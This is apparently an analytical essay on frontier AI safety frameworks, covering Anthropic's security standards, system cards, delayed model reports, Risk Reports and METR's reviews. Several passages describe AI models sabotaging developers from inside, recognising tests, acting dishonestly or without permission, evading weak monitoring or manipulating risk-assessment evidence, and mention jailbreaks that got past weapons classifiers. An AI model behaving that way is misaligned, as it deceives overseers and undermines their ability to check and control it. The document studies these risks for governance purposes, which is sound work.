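Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about many people using an unprotected model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to that risk. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which it could do without anyone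 stealing the weights.

The argument about weapons has some force, because a jailbreak that works for everyone can spread in an afternoon. But the number of employees who could steal the weights is a poor measure of the risk, because a single thief could post them online, as someone did with LLaMA. In its own report that month, Anthropic explained that stolen weights would allow the long, unmonitored exchanges "central to our threat model".

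The argument about AI research is weaker. A rival or hostile state that stole a model that could do a researcher's work could use it to speed up its own AI programme. Anthropic recognised a version of this danger in 2023, suggesting that a model might need ASL-4 protection if its weights would greatly help a malicious developer.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change because its defences fell short of the old standard. The company might have met that standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or noticed late that it had promised more than it intended. Anthropic published and explained the change before activating ASL-3. The two-party control it installed also offers some protection against the insiders it had just excluded from the standard, so its actual security may not have fallen, but Anthropic no longer had to show that this protection was good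 enough.

### Do cloud companies count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights can be no more secure than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but an executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.

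Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all the company's cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was outside the policy's scope, because he understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies.

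Habryka thought this reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But he had taken the exception to cover people with access to the weights themselves, and after asking around he still did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". He said he would push for a clearer version.

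An attack of this kind seems unlikely. Habryka himself estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He also thought Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically ambitious from the start. Still, a standard is hard to enforce if a senior employee cannot explain its central definition six months after the company adopted it.

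### What developers have disclosed since

No public table shows where each company stands on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4, but stressed that nobody had stated this publicly. If the estimate is right, most companies had not yet reached the security that Google DeepMind had matched to its own level 1.

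Work on the highest security level is still early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for advanced AI that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, or malicious change to them, as a "critical safety incident". A theft would therefore count even if nobody had yet used the stolen model to cause harm.

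Stolen training methods and design knowledge could help a competitor build a similar model without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 routes of attack for this kind of theft and proposes another five-level scale. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data do little to prevent. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to restrict training methods to staff who needed to know them, but its 2025 ASL-3 security report covered only the weights and left other secrets to the company's general security programme.

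## What developers publish about a model's risks

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's security or read its safety committee's minutes, so for most models they have only the report that the developer publishes, usually at launch. These reports began as summaries of a page or two, and some now exceed 200 pages. Over the same period, companies have disclosed much more about their models' dangers and less about how they build the models.

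### From model cards to system cards

In October 2018, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, posted *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented in January 2019. They proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with every trained model, covering the model's intended uses, training and test data, results and ethical problems. Their main concern was whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. One of their two example cards was for a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it gave the program's error rates by age and gender.

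OpenAI published a card of this kind for GPT-2 in 2019. In it, OpenAI warned that the model could not distinguish fact from fiction, and advised against using it in systems that interact with people unless the operator first studied the relevant biases. The card contained little about deliberate misuse, which OpenAI covered in its report on the staged release.

GPT-3's model card, from 2020, was also short. OpenAI named the main sources of training data, including a filtered copy of much of the web, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. It admitted that the model repeated itself, contradicted itself and reproduced prejudices. OpenAI gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, in a longer research paper. The card reported no tests for abilities that could cause severe harm.

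In April 2022 OpenAI published a "system card" for DALL·E 2. The new name reflected a wider scope than a model card's, since the harm a product can do depends on its filters and access rules as well as its model. OpenAI described those controls and how people might get around them. For example, a user who could not ask for blood could ask for a horse asleep in a pool of red liquid. OpenAI also reported that the system tended to draw lawyers as men and nurses as women. But it did not state a standard that the filters had to meet before more people could use the product.

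The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 covered far more, including false statements, privacy, weapons, hacking and the model's attempts at self-replication, and described the red-teamers' findings. Yet OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and computing power from the accompanying technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It had published such details for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

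The lack of published figures on training compute later made the safety frameworks harder to check. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to test their models each time effective compute grew by a certain factor, but outsiders who don't know how much computing power went into a model cannot tell when a test was due.

### What the frameworks added

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model low risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomy, and medium risk for persuasion. The persuasion rating was borderline. In tests on political opinions, the model's text was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 cases. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium.

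A reader can follow this from the evidence to the rating to the decision and object at any step, for instance by arguing that three cases in 12 deserved a higher score. GPT-4's card gave plenty of evidence but no rating. The new part of a modern card is therefore the finding on whether a model has reached a published threshold. Most of the rest of the card extends what OpenAI was already writing in 2022 and 2023.

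The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, makes a useful comparison with GPT-4's.

| Item | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and computing power | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Public and licensed data, in general terms | A longer list of types of source, still in general terms |
| General performance | Mostly in a separate technical report | In the card |
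| Dangerous abilities | Mainly experts' findings, described in words | Mainly scored tests in biology, hacking and autonomous work |
| Finding on thresholds | None | Had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and usage rules | Similar measures, under the ASL-3 standard |
| Misalignment | A short section, including the self-replication tests | A long assessment of deception, sabotage and whether the model notices tests |
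| The model's own welfare | Nothing | A separate assessment |
| Effects on jobs and on competition between developers | A section on each | No comparable sections |

The cards come from different companies, so some of the contrast is due to house style. The frameworks also don't explain every addition, since the RSP never called for an assessment of the model's welfare.

A stated finding can still be based on little evidence. To assess the model against its threshold on research work, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Even if those 16 were a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

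### Late and missing reports

In July 2023, at the White House, the leading developers promised to publish a report with each significant new model more powerful than any then available. They could decide for themselves which releases were significant. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its report on the model, called a system card, almost three months later. There were more disputed cases in 2025.

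Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. On 16 April, Google published a six-page card that critics called sparse and that did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller document with the framework's test results followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

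OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. OpenAI also launched a web page with safety scores for several of its models, including GPT-4.1.

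xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later, after safety researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission.

OpenAI's explanation is the strongest of these. If a model is weaker than one that has already passed the tests for biological weapons risk, repeating those tests will probably reveal little. But a less capable model can still behave worse. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after both were trained on insecure code. Google's explanation is weaker, because a model with millions of potential users poses much the same risk whatever its maker calls the release.

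All three companies had published a safety framework or a draft of one by then. Even when a framework specifies what a company should test, readers may not see the results until the model has been in use for weeks.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best-known measure of openness, also fell in 2025. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce it by scoring developers on 100 indicators.

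| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition and scored a different set of companies. Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers began asking companies to submit information instead of relying only on what they could find themselves. Many of the indicators concern data, labour and computing power, which developers had largely stopped discussing by the time of GPT-4. A company's score can therefore fall even if it publishes more about the risk that its models could help someone make biological weapons.

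### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card describes one model at about the time of its release. In the third version of its RSP, Anthropic added a second kind of document, the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks.

In October 2025 Anthropic had published a narrower document as a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with two reviews, one by others at the company and one by METR. The report judged the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

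In a full Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate how much risk remains from each threat after its safeguards, state whether a model has crossed a threshold and explain why the benefits justify proceeding. It must also report where its safeguards differed from those it previously described. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it.

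GovAI found no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Risk Reports are probably new, since no known document from before the frameworks weighs the combined risk of a developer's models, including unreleased ones, against their benefits.

The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and is 186 pages long. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out its argument about misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a chain of claims:

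- Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations may exist, but the expected harm is low.
- If a model does try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

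The last claim is weakest for the worst case, a model that is misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, and relies heavily on its earlier claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. It supports that claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training and tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

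The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it is questionable evidence of whether Claude can be trusted. The RSP says that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Regular reports let a company correct itself. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for 11 months. A system card written during those months would have made Anthropic's safeguards look better than they were.

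Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several other embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic, including that it had directly trained a production model on misaligned behaviour and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left these out.

### The rules for outside review

Anthropic's RSP requires an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it requires a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether the public version leaves out that much.

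Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

These rules have changed since February. Anthropic says the two changes that gave the trust more power date from April. The version that took effect in July includes the rest.

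| Rule | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting its board and the trust | The trust |
| Who can call for a review | Nobody, apart from the automatic rule | The trust |
| Redactions in the public version | As few as possible | As few as possible, with each one disclosed |
| Staff who see the unredacted report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 people |
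| Criticism inside the company | From reviewers separate from the authors | From colleagues, who need not be separate |

The trust's stronger role is an improvement, because managers can no longer choose a friendly reviewer on their own. But Anthropic sends the report to outsiders within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A critical review will therefore usually come too late to change the current decision, though it may embarrass the company or influence its next one.

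### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times when the automatic rule did not require it. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic produced during the review (METR, 2026).

In May METR (2026) examined the first Risk Report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because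 nobody had publicly reported, in the months since the model's release, that it had automated an important field.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They tended to agree that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or could contain them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

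They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the report is poor evidence of safety, because it would look much the same if the risk were higher. And if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report.

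Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because reviewers who know about it may write more gently. The RSP's rules for a full outside review would not allow such a veto.

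METR got much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for accelerating AI research. This disclosure rested on expected progress, so it does not settle whether METR was right about July, but it does mean that the automatic rule should apply to the next Risk Report if Anthropic redacts it heavily.

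Greater access did not let METR show readers more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still could not see the removed evidence and had to trust METR's judgement, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

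Cotra (2026) thinks, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. If Anthropic had promised that its monitoring would catch 95% of sabotage attempts in a specified test, a reviewer could run the test and find that the monitoring caught only 80%. No similar test could refute Anthropic's claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

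## How much of the change the frameworks caused

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without rating it against a published threshold, but it rated GPT-4o against one in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework is the obvious reason. Most other changes are harder to attribute to the frameworks, because much else happened to AI companies in the same years and nobody can directly observe what a company would have done without its framework.

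### Rival explanations

Models became far more capable. Anthropic recalls that they were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first RSP, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. Whatever it has promised, a company has more reason to test and restrict a model that can break into a browser than one that can only talk about doing so.

This explanation accounts for two of the strictest decisions of 2026 better than the frameworks do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, which the company's policy no longer listed. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was sometimes dishonest and acted without permission, faults outside the categories the company's framework tracked. Both companies had worked under frameworks for more than two years by then, so they may have extended the habit of holding models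 back to dangers the documents left out. But no written threshold is known to have forced either decision.

The companies also grew richer. Anthropic later reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related jobs. In the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, that share would have been two or three people, who could hardly have installed more than 100 new security controls.

The public and politicians began to take an interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that the first frameworks appeared when strict regulation seemed about as likely as it ever has. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun warning of catastrophe a few months before, and King Charles compared AI to the invention of fire soon after. AI companies that expected regulation had good reason to write their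 own rules first.

Governments also made specific requests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the promises companies made in July 2023. The companies said they would have insiders and independent experts attack their models, with attention to biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses and publish reports on their models' limits. These commitments could explain much of the later growth in testing, security and reporting, but they can't explain capability thresholds or promises to pause, which they didn't include.

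That October, before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after this request. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to test models, which gave developers a new reason to let outsiders test their models before launch. Later, California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks.

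These causes are hard to separate because they influenced one another. ARC Evals was promoting responsible scaling before the British request, so some of the government pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have come from the same people who helped Anthropic write its policy.

### What companies were already doing in 2023

The best baseline comes from records made close to the time of the first framework. Four months before it, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, including 25 who worked at such companies.

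The experts rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with each one. Risk assessment before release and dangerous capability evaluations both scored 1.9. Pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities scored 1.6. Company staff rated it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest score, 0.4, was for telling other developers before releasing a powerful model.

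The survey measured opinion rather than practice, and Schuett and colleagues thought its abstract wording had raised agreement. It is easier to support an emergency plan in general than one that takes a company's main product offline. The researchers also looked for public evidence of what the leading companies were doing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on dangerous capability evaluations and already used red-teaming. The researchers found no public sign of risk assessments before training, emergency response plans, chief risk officers or board risk committees.

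Several of these missing practices resemble commitments in Anthropic's first RSP, published that September. Anthropic promised tests during training, a plan for a model already on sale that turned out to be too capable, and a designated officer who reported to the board. This makes the RSP a plausible cause of those changes at Anthropic. However, experts already supported nearly all of these ideas, so another company might have adopted them without Anthropic's example. Schuett and colleagues said it was still an open question what exactly a company should do when it finds a dangerous capability, and Anthropic's policy answered that question in unusual detail.

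The next record, which resulted from the British request, was the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Published on 27 October, five weeks after the first RSP, it listed policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government also published 42 practices that it thought such companies should follow.

Before the summit opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies of six of the companies with that list, leaving out Inflection. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked each score. A policy earned two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for not meeting it, for a maximum of 84.

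| Company | Score | Its own scaling policy in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | None; referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | None published |
| Meta | 48% | None published |

Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind was about six points out of 84, the equivalent of three practices. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly in the section on capability scaling. Microsoft lost points there even though its answer described the thresholds of the joint Deployment Safety Board. Three developers without a published framework therefore described policies that matched about three-quarters of the government's list.

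That is fairly strong evidence that companies did not need a framework to adopt most of these practices, or at least to claim that they had. But the reviewers worked quickly and scored only what the companies wrote. The policies are also a slightly late baseline, because the companies had already read Anthropic's policy and were responding to a government that had told them which subjects to cover.

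Every company met one practice on the list, conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected it was too vague. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called most of the government's requests "fine asks" but thought company policies left out some key priorities.

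No company followed the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, which includes being ready to withdraw a model quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models in a day, but it did so because the American government ordered it to cut off foreign users, not because of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Moving the boundary

The comparison also depends on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after". Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a useful example because it involved both old and recent practices. The table shows the label each practice would get at three cutoff dates, counting an earlier version only if some developer had documented it before the cutoff. The first cutoff falls just before the release of GPT-4, the second is the day of the first RSP, and the third is the day Google DeepMind published its framework.

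| Practice in May 2025 | 1 March 2023 | 19 September 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and account bans for a model behind an API | Continued | Continued | Continued |
| Expert tests for help with biological weapons, triggered by a rule | New | Extended | Continued |
| Stronger safeguards required at a defined level of ability | New | New | Continued |
| Limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold weights | New | New | New |

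Moving the boundary by less than 15 months cuts the number of new practices from three to one. The label for the biology tests is the most sensitive to the boundary date. OpenAI published its experts' work on GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so a boundary at the end of that month would already make the tests "extended". The experts had started the previous August, so even the original label depends on using the publication date rather than the start date.

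The required safeguards stay new until Anthropic's own policy falls on the earlier side of the line.

September 2023 is the sensible dividing date for judging what the first framework added to the public record. For Google DeepMind, it is better to compare the company's own practices before and after May 2024, when it published its framework. Its rule that reaching a defined capability calls for stronger safeguards was new compared with its own earlier documents, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar rules.

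None of these labels shows what caused a practice. For example, the required safeguards in the last column count as "continued" because an earlier framework had introduced them.

### How companies kept their White House promises

Sixteen companies eventually made the White House commitments, but only some of them wrote frameworks, so their records allow a rough comparison between companies with and without one. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, they looked for public evidence from the company itself that it had kept its promise by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on about 76% of them. The team then settled the rest.

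The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with four.

In a 2024 review, Alaga and colleagues counted four companies with frameworks. Three of them were in this study, and they took the first three places. This ranking is some support for the frameworks' effect, but Microsoft, which had no framework of its own, finished only one indicator behind Google.

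A simpler explanation is that companies already inclined towards this work tend to do all of it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four of them founded in July 2023, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Money alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Apple is among the world's richest companies.

Weight security had the lowest score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They list Palantir at zero in their text but at 100% in their results table, which explains the difference. The five other companies with any points total about 267 percentage points, which averages to 17% across 16 companies, or 23% with Palantir's 100 added. At least ten companies showed no public evidence of any of the three measures they had promised: secure storage, limited access and a programme for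 detecting insider threats.

A zero here means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so it reflects disclosure more than security. Still, it suggests that a general promise to a government did little to make companies explain how they protected their weights. Anthropic got credit for an insider risk programme because it described one as part of its security standard. It published a much fuller account when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after the study's cut-off. In this area, its framework produced more public evidence than the White House promise had.

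Wang and colleagues also explained that it is hard to tell what the commitments caused because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They suggested that companies report, perhaps after six months, what they had done about each commitment, partly to show whether they had made any changes they would not have made anyway.

### Did one framework lead to the others?

GovAI agrees with Anthropic that the RSP influenced other developers, and thinks that many modelled their frameworks on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both preparing policies when they answered the British request, but that was five weeks after the RSP, so they may have started before or after it. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these policies and perhaps their timing. It is less clear whether the two companies would have written policies without the RSP.

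The Seoul summit of May 2024 is at least as likely as the first scaling policies to have prompted the later frameworks. METR reports that sixteen companies promised frameworks there and four more joined afterwards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not. Making a public promise to governments evidently led some companies to publish a framework, but not all of them.

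Publishing a framework also did not lead companies to copy the best parts of one another's. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company combining the leading practices its peers had already adopted would score 51%, almost three times the median.

### What insiders say

People who worked under a framework can describe how it affected decisions, which the documents do not show, but they also have reasons to exaggerate.

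Anthropic had hoped its RSP would work in four ways. The policy would force the company to treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models, and it would encourage competitors to follow. Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade others of the danger. By the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be ready to help with protections that no company could manage alone.

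In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and the other two had not. Its main example was the classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 standard, which block help with biological weapons. It said it had met the standard at reasonable cost and that some other companies had since built similar classifiers.

Anthropic was explaining why it had just dropped its promise to pause, so it had an interest in presenting the policy as worthwhile but in need of repair. The claim about classifiers is still believable because it is specific and because the classifiers had little obvious commercial appeal. They made the model more expensive to run and blocked some innocent customers. However, Anthropic had already put filters on its public model by July 2023, so the RSP explains only why the later ones were so much stronger.

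According to Karnofsky, making a model resistant to jailbreaks took work from many departments, including those that ran the product, handled customers' complaints and dealt with the cloud companies that also sell Claude. Many of them had other priorities. The RSP gave them a common goal and made one officer responsible for coordinating the work. Karnofsky's strong impression is that the goal got the priority it did because of the policy.

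He was well placed to see this because he started advising on the RSP about a year after Anthropic adopted it, and joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on it. He also has an interest in thinking such policies mattered, since he helped develop the idea with METR in 2023 and works for the company he is describing. But he admits doubts that someone promoting the policy would leave out. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth so much effort, and he calls the effect on security mixed. He says the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security team, which he thinks was good, and to concentrate on protecting weights and limiting outgoing data, which he is less sure about.

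Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed part of this in the comments under Karnofsky's post. He thought anyone could get past a model's safeguards on a particular question in about ten hours, which would make the classifiers a poor example of success. The attack he cited involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that attack replied that they later found a method that worked for biology, but that it took roughly 40 hours and the flaw was fixed after they reported it. The classifiers had made an attack take more work, but not enough to stop a determined group.

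Karnofsky and Habryka also argued about the frameworks' overall effect. Karnofsky wrote that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had significantly changed how companies behave. Habryka at first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had centred on the RSP. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that the policy had helped to organise a lot of work that would have made sense without it. Habryka then agreed that he had overstated the share and put it at 15–20% of the work at Anthropic. He thought most of the rest came from other beliefs about risk and from what helped sell the product.

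Habryka's first figure gave the RSP more credit than his second, even though he was a critic. He had been arguing that frameworks absorbed people and money that could have gone into campaigning for direct regulation, and a large share supported that argument. His willingness to lower the figure makes the second more credible than the first. It is still an outsider's guess with no method behind it, and he did not say exactly what he was counting, although the discussion was about safety work.

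Karnofsky's claim and Habryka's estimate are compatible. If 200 people at a company work on safety and the framework determines what 30 to 40 of them do, most of that work would continue without the framework. Those 30 to 40 could still make a large difference if they control the safeguards that a model needs before launch.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, accepts much of the company's account of its successes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he reads that account as evidence that even softly binding commitments were very good for safety, as long as Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter, and he regrets their loss for that reason. He also suspects that by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic was mostly deciding whether it found its own arguments reasonable. If so, the policy had begun to constrain Anthropic's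 decisions less even before the company rewrote it.

Karnofsky has become less confident that the wording of frameworks changes how companies behave. He used to think companies would compete to write better policies, which would then improve their behaviour. He now thinks a policy works mainly when employees who already care about its purpose use it to get things done, and other companies then copy the results they can see. A company that adopted a policy only to look good would probably ignore it, or drop it once it became burdensome. On this view, the same document could change a great deal at Anthropic and almost nothing at a company where nobody senior took it seriously.
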